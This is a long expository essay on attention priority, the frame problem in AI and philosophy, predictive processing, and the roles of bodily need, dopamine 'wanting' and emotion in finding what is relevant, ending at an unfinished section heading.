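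Continuing to notice something that once brought a reward can be useful if it is likely to bring one again. This lasting attention can also conflict with what a person now wants. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this ordinary process may partly explain why drug-related sights attract the attention of people with an addiction.

### Three sources of priority

Researchers had long divided the causes of attention into "bottom-up" causes (the physical salience of a stimulus) and "top-down" causes (the person's current goals). Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2012) argued in *Top-down versus bottom-up attentional control* that this division fails because a growing number of cases fit neither group. They proposed a third source, selection history, which is the lingering effect of what a person has attended to before and the results of doing so.

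Defining "top-down" as anything that comes from the viewer would preserve the old division, but the term would then cover both the participant's intention to find the odd shape and the habit that interferes with it. The colour that used to earn her money attracts her attention because of her past, not because of the display, so this habit would count as top-down too.

*What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* raises the opposite complaint, that selection history is too broad a category to be very useful. The category does cover several different effects. People give extra weight to places where targets often appear and less to places where distractors often appear, and they favour colours they have spent a long time looking for. Anderson has concluded that three categories are too few if each is supposed to be a separate mechanism, but neither objection shows that the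 original two were enough.

Many researchers think that the three sources meet in a priority map. Like a saliency map, it gives each place a number, and attention goes to the highest peak, as *Selection history* explains. In the simplest version the contributions add up:

priority = conspicuity + bearing on the current goal + selection history

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the jacket scores 6 for conspicuity and the plants score 1. If the walker is looking for greenery, her goal might add 7 to the plants, giving them 8 to the jacket's 6. If she also took part in the reward experiment last week and red was her highly rewarded colour, that history might raise the jacket's score by 3 to 9, and she would look at it first even though she is looking for greenery.

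The brain may combine salience and relevance to the goal in several places rather than one. *ATTENTION MODULATES STIMULUS REPRESENTATIONS IN NEURAL FEATURE DIMENSION MAPS* describes separate maps for colour, motion and other features, each of which combines the two. When a gardener looks for green weeds among strawberries, her colour map gives weight to the weeds because she is looking for them and to a red strawberry because it stands out. A hummingbird scores highly on her motion map.

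Sisk, Remington and Jiang (2018), in *The Risks of Downplaying Top-Down Control*, doubt that everything feeds into a single map. They suggest that goals affect where people attend, while search habits affect how they shift their attention, and that goals often dominate when the sources conflict. Theeuwes replied, in *Visual Selection*, that there may well be several maps, but that some master map must determine the outcome because the eyes can point to only one place at a time. Wu's kicker, with two balls and one body, faces the same constraint. The competition therefore has to produce one winner, but the brain could select it without first adding all the contributions together.

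Recent evidence suggests that the brain keeps goals and history distinct while they compete. Koevoet, Van Moorselaar and colleagues (2026), in *Past and present goals are represented concurrently during visual search*, reanalysed scalp recordings of electrical activity in people searching for a target that appeared at random in one of eight places. People responded faster when the target was close to where it had been on the previous trial, although its previous location did not predict the next one. The researchers could detect both the current and the previous location in the recordings at the same time, though the signal for the current one was stronger.

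In a second experiment, a cue told people in advance exactly where the target would appear. The target's previous location still showed up in the brain recordings, but it no longer significantly affected how fast people responded and had only a modest effect on their accuracy. So the brain can keep a trace of an old target that makes little difference to behaviour when the current goal is definite enough. This fits Sisk and colleagues' view that goals often dominate, and it is a reason not to assume that every trace in the brain affects behaviour much.

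History can also affect which goal a person sets. *The Attention Habit II* (Anderson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people may report either of two targets in different colours, and the mix of other objects makes one colour quicker to search. People tended to search the colour that had once earned them a reward, even when the other would have been faster. They tended to avoid a colour that had once come with electric shocks, although such colours usually attract attention when people are not choosing where to look. Highly anxious people instead favoured the shock colour. If past rewards help to determine what people decide to look for, then goals and history are not separate influences that can simply be added together.

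Anderson goes further, proposing that goals and selection history are two kinds of influence from memory, and that conspicuous things attract attention when no influence from memory is strong enough to compete. On this view, the jacket catches the walker's eye mainly because she has not yet decided what to look for.

*Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) describes recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Some neurons fire strongly for a red vertical bar and weakly for a green horizontal one. When both bars are in such a neuron's patch of the visual field, it fires at about the average of the two rates, so its signal is ambiguous. But when the monkey is searching for one of the bars, the neuron responds almost as if the other were not there. Priority therefore affects not only where the eyes go but also which object the rest of the brain receives a clear signal about.

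Most of these experiments use artificial displays, which Woodman explains let researchers control every feature and keep a lifetime of visual knowledge from affecting the results. The experimenter chooses the shapes and colours, says what to look for and decides which colour earns a reward. No one makes these choices for the walker. A priority map can explain why the plants rank above the jacket once she is looking for green, but not how wanting water led her to look for green rather than listen for a stream or follow cattle tracks.

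## The frame problem: finding what is relevant without checking everything

The walker at the fork rightly ignores how many stones lie in the path, what day of the week it is and who invented the compass, and she does so without checking each one for relevance. The frame problem, in its general form, is the question of how an agent does this. A value-of-information calculation starts from a list of possibilities, and a priority map ranks what is in view once the viewer knows what to look for, so neither explains how the agent narrowed down what to consider in the first place.

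The frame problem takes its name from a narrower problem in artificial intelligence (AI). In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program to reason about actions in formal logic, and found they had to tell it everything an action leaves unchanged. People who say researchers have solved the frame problem usually mean this narrower problem.

### What an action leaves unchanged

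The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. A program has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the program can prove only that the object is in the garden, because its rules leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

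The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state, for example, that moving does not affect colour and painting does not affect position. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a program that knows M actions and N properties needs almost M × N axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 trivial axioms. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem while proving that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. They report having to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number (quoted in Dietrich, 2020, *When Science Confronts Philosophy*).

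Common sense instead assumes by default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a program concludes that a red object stayed red when someone moved it. The program must be able to withdraw that conclusion if it is then told that the person moved the object into a pot of paint.

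Researchers therefore developed logics that allow a program to withdraw conclusions, but these had problems too. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as few changes as possible may conclude that the gun somehow came unloaded during the wait and the victim survived, because that story contains no more changes than the one in which he dies.

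Later methods avoid this. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter developed one that uses a single statement for each property. For example, an object is red after an action if the action made it red, or if it was already red and the action was not one that changes colour. A thousand such statements can replace nearly 100,000. The encyclopedia describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved", and for its original purpose that seems right. But someone still has to think of and list the actions that change colour, including those involving the pot of paint.

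### A robot, a battery and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees the battery on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along with the battery.

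The designers build R1D1 to work out the side effects of its plans. Given the same wagon, it proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

The designers then give R2D1 a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it answers that it is acting, by ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and listing each one, and then its bomb goes off as well.

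People seem to manage what R2D1 cannot. Dennett describes making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight, which requires him to know that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and a vast number of other mundane facts. He thinks about none of them, but he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty. His behaviour is sensitive to all this information, and it is hard to see how it could be unless something in him checks for it.

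Besides lacking time to check every fact, an agent faces what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called a regress of contexts. The agent has to examine a fact to label it irrelevant, so to save time it needs a rule for skipping facts unseen, such as "ignore the colour of the walls". But no such rule is safe everywhere, since wall colour matters if someone has painted the room to hide the door. The rule needs a condition that restricts it to ordinary rooms. To apply that condition, the agent has to pick out the features that show what kind of room it is in. This is another problem of relevance, and a rule for solving it would need conditions too.

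Faster machinery does not stop the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. It is still a mystery how an agent would work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the frame problem ruled out any computational account of how people form beliefs. He argued that in ordinary thinking, as in science, anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else. He called the problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In 1987 he added that AI did not work because nobody had a formal theory of relevance. AI now does many things very well, and still nobody has such a theory. Either these systems identify what is relevant by some other means, which researchers can investigate by testing language models, or their tasks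 require less of this ability than Fodor supposed.

### Searching from both ends

Hayes thought philosophers had misunderstood his problem. In a 1987 paper that Dietrich quotes, he explains that when he walks through a door, his position changes but his hair colour and where his granny is sitting do not. He wanted an economical way to state this in logic, and he promised to deal with "some of the sillier misunderstandings" of this aim. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all".

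Hayes is surely right about the history of the term. Dietrich replies that the logicians have only found ways to avoid the problem, because their solutions work within strong restrictions and nobody can know in advance everything a change will affect. That is a fair point about the wider problem. He also holds that the problem is intractable because it is philosophical and philosophy cannot solve its major problems, but this argument will persuade only people who already agree.

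Lormand (1991) gives a more useful reply in *Framing the Frame Problem*, first separating the two problems and then trying to solve both. He imagines a computer whose only task is to report all the effects of an event. Every effect is relevant to this task, so the computer has none to ignore, but it still has to work out what stays the same. The narrow problem can therefore arise without the wide one.

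Lormand recommends that the robots use a familiar AI method, searching from the plan and the goal at the same time. He compares testing a plan to finding a way through a labyrinth. Dennett's robots start at the entrance and wander until they happen on the exit. Two people would do better to start at opposite ends and stop when one comes across the other's trail. Suppose each fact leads to ten others in either direction, and the path from plan to goal is six steps long. A search from one end may have to try a million paths, while two searches of three steps each try about 2,000 in total.

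A robot using this method starts from its goal, a battery that is safe from the bomb, and works backward to find that the two must be far apart. It then works forward from its plan, using only rules that affect where the battery and the bomb are, so it never considers the colour of the walls. One of these rules is that anything on a wagon moves with it. The robot checks what is on the wagon, finds both the battery and the bomb, and looks for another plan.

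This works as long as the robot can tell which rules affect the positions of the battery and the bomb, but in some circumstances almost anything could affect them. The philosopher John Haugeland pointed out that the bomb might not ride along if a string tied it to the doorknob. Lormand adds that the wheels' turning would matter if their squeaking set off the bomb. He proposes that the robot rank its rules by how reliable they are, how likely their conditions are to hold, and how useful they have been. It tries the best rules first and moves down the list only if they fail. It assumes that there is no string, though it can check when the stakes are high.

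Fodor complained that nobody had made a serious proposal about which rules of thumb to use. Lormand replies that he has just made three. He thinks filling in the rankings is then ordinary empirical work, and that finding out how often people put bombs on wagons is no deeper a problem than finding out what shapes wagons have.

Lormand takes a similar approach to Fodor's "fridgeons". A fridgeon is any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. A program that tracked every such change would never finish, and Fodor concluded that it would need a theory of relevance to exclude such silly concepts. Lormand's program keeps the definition of a fridgeon in a dictionary and records only that the fridge is on. When asked whether a particular neutron is a fridgeon, the program works out the answer and then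 discards it. Only a system that constantly needed facts about individual fridgeons would have to store and update them all.

Lormand's rankings escape the regress because they don't have to be right every time. The robot assumes, without proof, that it is in an ordinary room until something goes wrong, and sometimes that will be too late. People run the same risk. Dietrich gives the example of someone who puts her keys in an unusual place, fails to update her belief about where they are, and then cannot find them. He suggests that people update whatever seems obviously relevant at the time and ignore the rest. So the regress is an objection to any method that is supposed never to miss a relevant fact, and people don't have such a method either.

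We still need to explain why people's defaults are as good as they are. Fodor objected that pointing to human limits does not show where an agent should draw the boundary. Ranking information by its past usefulness offers a partial answer, but the ranking stores old judgements of relevance, so it will work badly in situations unlike those the agent has met.

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, doubts that any computation could fill this gap. She argues that computers respond to the formal features of symbols, whereas relevance depends on what things mean. Her example is the rule that you should bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in many wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. Language models have weakened this example, since they process strings of symbols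 and can recognise an invitation in almost any wording. They may not grasp meaning in her sense, but they can often identify what the rule applies to.

Lormand's robots also have their goals from the start. He mentions the suspicion that activating the right goal at the right time poses a deeper problem, but says he knows of no attempt to show what that problem is. Dennett's sandwich-maker has to notice the smoke from the next room even though his current goal would not lead him to search for it. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa attributes much of this ability to emotion.

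### Opposed processes

The psychologist John Vervaeke thinks that reasoning over stored facts cannot explain how agents find what is relevant. In a talk, *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, he argues that any object has more properties than anyone could count. To represent an object at all, an agent has to pick out a few properties that are relevant to the agent and bind them together. Representing facts therefore already requires an ability to find what is relevant.

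Vervaeke calls the ability "relevance realization" and set out a theory of it in 2012 with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards. They argue that a theory of relevance should describe a process that keeps adjusting what an agent attends to. They do not try to define relevance, because what is relevant in one situation may have nothing in common with what is relevant in the next. They compare it to biological fitness. Speed makes one animal fit and a thick shell another, so no list of traits would cover every case, but Darwin could still explain how animals become fit.

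The process they propose consists of pairs of tendencies that pull against each other, an arrangement called opponent processing. The nervous system controls the heart this way, with one set of nerves speeding it up and another slowing it down. One cognitive pair is exploiting, which means using what has worked, and exploring, which means trying something else. Other pairs set general-purpose methods against specialised ones, and concentrating on one thing against spreading effort over several.

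Suppose the walker settles in dry hills and fetches water every day. Most days she goes to the best spring she knows, and on the others she tries somewhere new. If she explored on a fixed one day in ten, she would waste about 36 days in a good year, and in a drought she would still go to a failing spring nine days out of ten. Now suppose that each disappointing day makes her a little more likely to explore, and each good day a little less. In a good year she almost stops exploring. When the spring begins to fail, she explores more and more until she finds another, then explores less again. She never consults a rule that lists the signs of a failing spring and when each one counts.

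This answers the regress better than a longer list of rules would, because the adjustment depends on results and the agent has no conditions to check. It also fits an observation in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), which describes how statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose which variables to include. According to the paper, something newly relevant can enter a system only from outside, through another witness, another vantage point or exploration.

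But the balance between exploring and exploiting determines only how much to explore. The walker could try other springs, dig a well, collect dew or sing to the clouds, and something has already narrowed these options to the few that might work. The adjustment also needs a measure of success. Here the measure is how much water she brings home, which counts as success only because she needs water. With a different measure, the same process would teach her about something else, such as boundary stones.

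### How precision weights an error

Another proposed solution comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and processes mainly the errors in those predictions. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, explains that the brain can correct an error by changing its model of the world to fit the input, or the agent can act so that the input comes to fit the prediction. Theorists call the latter "active inference". For example, a person who predicts that she will have a coffee keeps moving until she has one.

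The brain should not give every error the same weight, since some signals are more trustworthy than others. Precision is the estimated reliability of a signal. In the mathematics it is one divided by the variance, so a signal that scatters widely has low precision. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped uncertainty about a single quantity, the correction is

new estimate = old estimate + w × error

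w = signal precision / (signal precision + precision of the old estimate)

Suppose the walker expects a stream to be 100 metres away, give or take 20 metres (one standard deviation). She hears running water that seems to be 60 metres away, so the error is 40 metres. On a still day she can judge such distances by ear to within about 10 metres. The precision of the sound is 1/100 and the precision of her expectation is 1/400, so w is 0.8, and she revises her estimate by 32 metres to 68. In a strong wind she can judge them only to within 40 metres. The precision of the sound drops to 1/1,600, w is 0.2, and the same error moves her estimate by 8 metres, to 92.

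Precision also accounts for television static. Every frame produces a large error, but the viewer has learned that these errors don't reliably indicate anything and so gives them little weight.

One attraction of the theory as a response to the frame problem is that an agent that attends to errors need not list everything that stays the same, so it would avoid R1D1's pointless proofs. If the walls keep their colour, the prediction holds and nothing further happens, but if they suddenly turn green, there is an error even though the agent never searched for one.

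R1's mistake is harder to prevent in this way, because R1 has to foresee what pulling the wagon will do, and the first large error it would register is the explosion. Supporters of the theory therefore combine three elements: prior probabilities rule out most possibilities at the start, precision determines which errors count, and active inference compares the expected results of different actions. But like R1D1, an agent that compares results in advance has to decide which ones to work out. Unless its model of the world already links wagons to what is on them, and leaves out the number of times the wheels turn, it faces the frame problem again when it plans.

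Vervaeke has tried to unite the two approaches, and he discusses this work in Active Inference Insights' *Exploring the Mind*. With Brett Andersen and Mark Miller, he proposed in 2022 that relevance realization consists of trade-offs in precision-weighting. A walker who gives too much weight to sounds will change her mind with every gust of wind. If she gives too much weight to her expectations, she will walk past a stream that isn't where she thought it was. No fixed weighting is right in all conditions, so the two tendencies have to keep correcting each other.

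### What the critics say is missing

Reynolds thinks the theory assumes too much. An agent can use Bayesian reasoning, which the theory attributes to the brain, to revise the probabilities of hypotheses it already has, but not to work out which hypotheses to consider. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and realises that a snake could have come through it. He can then weigh the evidence for the snake, but he could not have thought of it by revising how likely each of his previous suspects was.

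*The frame problem in quantitative practice* makes the corresponding point about statistics. An analyst who wants the probability of Y given X₁, X₂ and so on must choose the Xs before calculating anything. In the walker's case, the formula for w gave the sound she heard the right influence on her estimate of the distance to the stream, but it did not determine that she should estimate that distance.

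A supporter could answer that evolution and experience have already supplied the hypotheses, in the form of nested expectations about the world and the body. Reynolds reports that Linson and colleagues argued in 2018 that active inference "dissolves" the frame problem in roughly this way. He finds the idea plausible but suspects that it redescribes the ability instead of explaining it. Animals do find what matters to them, so a theorist can always credit them with whatever expectations would produce this behavior. To explain the ability, the theorist would have to say which expectations an animal has and derive from them when it will stop feeding and flee.

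Reynolds prefers to start, as Dreyfus did, from the body and its skills. An animal's body puts some things near and others out of reach, and limits what it can do about them. A rabbit may treat its burrow as a refuge when a predator is about and as a bed at other times, without first classifying the situation. The regress would then end in a trained readiness to respond, which requires no further rule. This leaves much unexplained, and Reynolds admits that Dreyfus gave no detailed account of how such readiness works.

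He also argued in 2024 that AI built on predictive processing had not clearly matched people's flexibility. That argument was always weaker than the one about hypotheses. Other kinds of AI have since become far more flexible, which suggests that a machine can do much of what Dreyfus thought required a body. This progress does little to support predictive processing, because the most successful of these systems do not implement it.

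Darius Parvizi-Wayne, who hosted the discussion with Vervaeke, makes a broader claim in *What active inference still can't do* (2025). He examines a new account that claims to solve the problem of relevance with active inference, along with earlier attempts, and concludes that none of them explains how agents find what is relevant. In his view, every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. The failure would be a bigger problem for active inference because its supporters present it as a theory of all cognition.

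### Reliable signals that do not matter

Even if precision-weighting could find the relevant signals, precision would be a poor measure of their importance. If the letters on the boundary stone are too sharp to misread, they are almost completely reliable evidence of who owns the field, but they are still useless to the walker.

An unreliable signal can be very important. Suppose that a rustle in the grass is a snake one time in twenty and the wind otherwise. Stepping around the spot is a loss of 1 for the walker, and walking on is a loss of 100 if there is a snake. Her expected loss from walking on is 5, which is more than 1, so she should step around, even though nineteen out of twenty detours are unnecessary. A signal's importance depends on the stakes as well as its reliability, and reliability does not determine the stakes.

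Predictive theorists reply by treating an organism's needs as expectations. On their account, the walker's brain expects her body to contain enough water, and thirst is an error relative to that expectation. If the expectation has very high precision, this error, rather than the boundary stone, will dominate her behaviour.

This makes "precision" cover two different things. The precision she gives to the sound of a stream is an estimate of how far she can trust her ears, and it can be wrong on a windy day. The precision of her expectation of having enough water reflects how badly she needs water. After a day without drinking, she has excellent evidence that the expectation is false. If its precision were only an estimate of reliability, she should conclude that she is the sort of creature that goes without water, but she keeps looking for a stream. If natural selection set that precision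 by eliminating animals that settled for being thirsty, then it came from what a body requires to stay alive.

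## Bodily need, wanting and emotion as sources of weight

The walker looks for a stream because her body has lost water. An animal stays alive only while its body keeps water, salt, temperature and much else within narrow bounds. Physiologists call this regulation homeostasis and the ideal level of each quantity its set point. As a quantity moves away from its set point, whatever would restore it becomes more attractive. Warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) adds that even the nasty taste of seawater becomes rewarding to someone short of sodium.

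Theories of learning usually take rewards as given. Animals seek rewards, and a reward is whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to escape this circle by calculating reward from the state of the body. They measure how far the body is from its set points, call this distance the drive, and define the reward of an outcome as the fall in drive that it brings:

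reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the shortfall and a sip supplies one unit of water. For an animal four units short, the sip lowers drive from 16 to 9, so it is worth 7. The same sip is worth 1 to an animal one unit short. It is worth −1 to an animal already at its set point, because it takes the body past that point.

An animal has many needs, so the full formula combines them:

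D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the present level of the i-th quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants. If n is 4 and m is 2, a single need again gives the squared distance, but several needs now compete. Say the walker is one unit short of food. With plenty of water in her, a bite that makes up the shortfall is worth 1. If she is also four units short of water, the bite lowers her drive only from about 16.03 to 16, so it is worth 0.03. Real animals behave somewhat like this. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

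They also prove that an animal that maximises these rewards keeps its body as close as it can to the set points, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Without that discount, the total reward would depend only on the first and last states. A walker who started four units short and ended at her set point would collect 16 in total whether she drank at once or nearly died of thirst first, because the reward from the final drink would exactly offset her earlier losses.

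The body takes time to absorb a drink, yet drinking is rewarding immediately. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect of food and water from their taste and smell. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. One group received the water by mouth and the other through a tube into the stomach. Only the group that received it by mouth learned to peck. But when researchers varied the share of water delivered by each route, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount.

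Such estimates can be wrong. Saccharin is attractive although it contains no calories, perhaps because its sweetness leads the brain to expect some. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very palatable food, regardless of need. This fits the behaviour, but it means that even the reward from eating doesn't come only from a fall in drive.

### Wanting apart from liking

The green plants don't quench the walker's thirst, so the homeostatic account has to explain their pull through what she has learned about them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argue that learning is only part of the explanation. They propose that the brain chemical dopamine gives a cue "incentive salience", which makes it attractive and hard to ignore. They call the resulting motivation "wanting", in quotation marks because it can occur without a conscious desire.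 They distinguish it from liking, the pleasure of a reward, and from learning to predict the reward.

Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards but does not produce pleasure, as many researchers once assumed it did. Researchers can measure pleasure separately from pursuit by watching facial reactions, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating dopamine systems made rats pursue food more without showing any more pleasure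 in it.

Separating wanting from prediction is harder. Dopamine neurons often respond strongly to cues that predict a reward. According to an influential theory, they signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and the animal uses this error to update the cue's value. In the simplest version of the theory, a cue's value depends only on what has followed it, so a cue that has only preceded something disgusting should repel the animal until something better follows the cue.

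### The salt experiment

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this prediction on 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall.

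The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that induce the bodily signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. The sugar lever attracted them no more than before, and they still ignored the third.

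None of the rats had yet tasted salt in the new state. When they did, later that day, they showed 40 times as many signs of liking it as on any earlier day, but the lever did not become more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction.

A running record of past rewards cannot explain this, because every past pairing had been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the brain adjusts the learned value of a cue to the body's current state. Leaving out rewards expected later, it is

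present value = learned value + log κ

where κ is 1 as long as the state is the one in which the animal learned about the cue. If the lever's learned value is −2 and salt deficiency raises log κ to 5, the lever is suddenly worth 3. The formula alone does not explain why the deficiency changed the value of the salt lever and not the sugar lever. According to Robinson and Berridge, the rats remembered that this lever meant saltiness, and their brains valued saltiness afresh.

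The homeostatic account gives the same result under the same assumption. Suppose a pulse of salt supplies two units of sodium. For a rat at its set point, drive rises from 0 to 4, so the salt is worth −4. For a rat three units short, drive falls from 9 to 1, so the salt is worth 8. A rat that expects salt when it sees the lever could work out the new value before tasting any, and Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that works this way. The experiment is therefore evidence against stored values, but not against bodily need as the source of reward.

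Later work has brought the two theories closer together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt reduced the activity of dopamine neurons in rats with enough sodium. In sodium-depleted rats, the same taste produced peaks in activity larger than those the researchers had previously seen for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) explains such responses with a model in which need adjusts the signals that drive learning.

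The theories still differ on anticipation. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience cannot explain this, since it depends on the body's present state and the animals were not yet cold. Their own model can, because in it an animal gains reward by avoiding a future deviation from the body's normal state.

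The salt result also has limits. In earlier experiments, rats that had to choose an action to get salt failed until they had tasted it while salt-deficient. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats succeeded because they had a distinctive cue to respond to. If so, a new need can change what attracts an animal before it changes which actions the animal will choose.

### Emotion and the frame problem

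Thirst and salt hunger concern quantities the body can measure. The body has no set point for insults or for smoke from the next room, but people notice both at once. De Sousa argued in 1987 that emotions make this possible and are nature's answer to the frame problem. In his view, an emotion fixes what an agent notices and which inferences it draws, so the agent doesn't have to check everything else for relevance.

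Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* develops this proposal by comparing emotion with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The visual system works fast and automatically because it uses only a small part of what the person knows. De Sousa suggests that emotions "temporarily mimic" this restriction in the rest of our thinking. If the walker hears a rattle in the grass, her fear directs her attention to the sound and to ways of escape, and she does not consider who owns the field.

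A red light on an aircraft's instrument panel can terrify a pilot, though nobody is born afraid of one. De Sousa explains this by "paradigm scenarios", each of which pairs a type of situation with a set of normal responses to it. Children learn the first ones in daily life and later add to them from stories, art and the surrounding culture. Pilots learn to fear the warning light through years of training.

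The regress of relevance may seem to start again here, since something has to recognise which scenario the agent is in. The best reply is probably that a rough resemblance is enough to set off the emotion. The emotion is then a default, like the rankings Lormand gave his robots, and so is sometimes wrong.

Seager thinks such mistakes support the theory. He retells the story of a man who cleaned petrol tankers by filling them with water to force out the flammable vapour. One tank was too dark for him to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He surely knew enough to infer that the flame could ignite the vapour, and the inference is very easy. People seldom miss what is relevant because the logic is too hard. On de Sousa's account, the man's knowledge did not help him because no fear brought it to mind.

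The account is still an outline. Seager admits that he is making a big assumption in saying that emotions direct attention to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet say how the brain does this. Fear might have led Dennett's first robot to check where the bomb was, but to foresee the explosion it would also have had to consider that things on a wagon move with it.

De Sousa and Seager disagree about what an emotion reveals. De Sousa holds that emotions can detect real features of the world, which he calls axiological properties, such as the danger of a snake. Seager thinks that the mind projects these properties onto things, as it may do with colour. We see red as a smooth coating on a tomato, though arguably no physical property is like that. But he does not think the projection is arbitrary, since it depends on what the surroundings offer a creature, for good or ill. Seager is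 afraid of spiders and trembles at the thought of a video in which children calmly catch, roast and eat giant tarantulas. To the children the spiders are food, and his fear does not show that they have overlooked a danger.

### Reasoning without feeling

If emotions do what de Sousa says, people who lose much of their emotional response but keep their intelligence should reason well and still have trouble deciding what matters. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients like this in *Descartes' Error* (1994). One, whom he called Elliot, had frontal lobe damage from a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot did well on tests of intelligence and memory. He could list plenty of sensible ways to handle a social problem, but after doing so he remarked that he "still wouldn't know what to do". At work he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort documents by date, size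 or relevance to the case.

Another patient with frontal damage spent most of half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, and he agreed at once. He was rather like the robot that sat outside the room listing what it could ignore, in that each consideration he raised was reasonable but none led him to stop deliberating.

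In akinetic mutism, people are awake but hardly speak or move. Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen reported in 1983 on a woman who entered this state after a stroke in her left frontal lobe. When she recovered, she said that she had been able to follow conversations but had had nothing to say, and that nothing had "mattered". Nothing she took in seems to have had any weight with her, unlike Damasio's indecisive patient, who had too many considerations and no way to rank them.

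These cases fit de Sousa's thesis well, but they are weak evidence for it. Brain damage rarely removes just one ability. Elliot may have lost some ability to plan or to learn from mistakes along with his emotions, and that loss may have caused his indecision. The woman described her condition after it had ended, and her stroke had also damaged areas that help start movements, so she may have inferred from her inaction that she had not cared. Doctors are also more likely to write up patients who fit a striking pattern.

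Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that past experience attaches bodily reactions to options, such as a tight stomach at a bad one, and that these reactions rule out some options before reasoning begins. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1997 with a card game in which two decks paid more per card but lost money overall. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks, and began to avoid them, apparently before they could say why. Patients with frontal damage showed no such reaction and kept choosing badly, even though some had worked out which decks were bad.

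Other researchers have undermined much of this evidence. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to reverse an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove that run, patients with frontal damage did as well as healthy people, so the patients' difficulty may have been in changing their minds. People whose bodily reactions are weak because of nerve disease can also play the game well.

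The criticism weakens Damasio's position more than de Sousa's. De Sousa's thesis does not depend on bodily reactions such as sweating hands, because an emotion could direct attention without first producing one. But the card game no longer gives his thesis much support, and the remaining evidence comes mostly from a few memorable patients.

### When wanting outlasts liking

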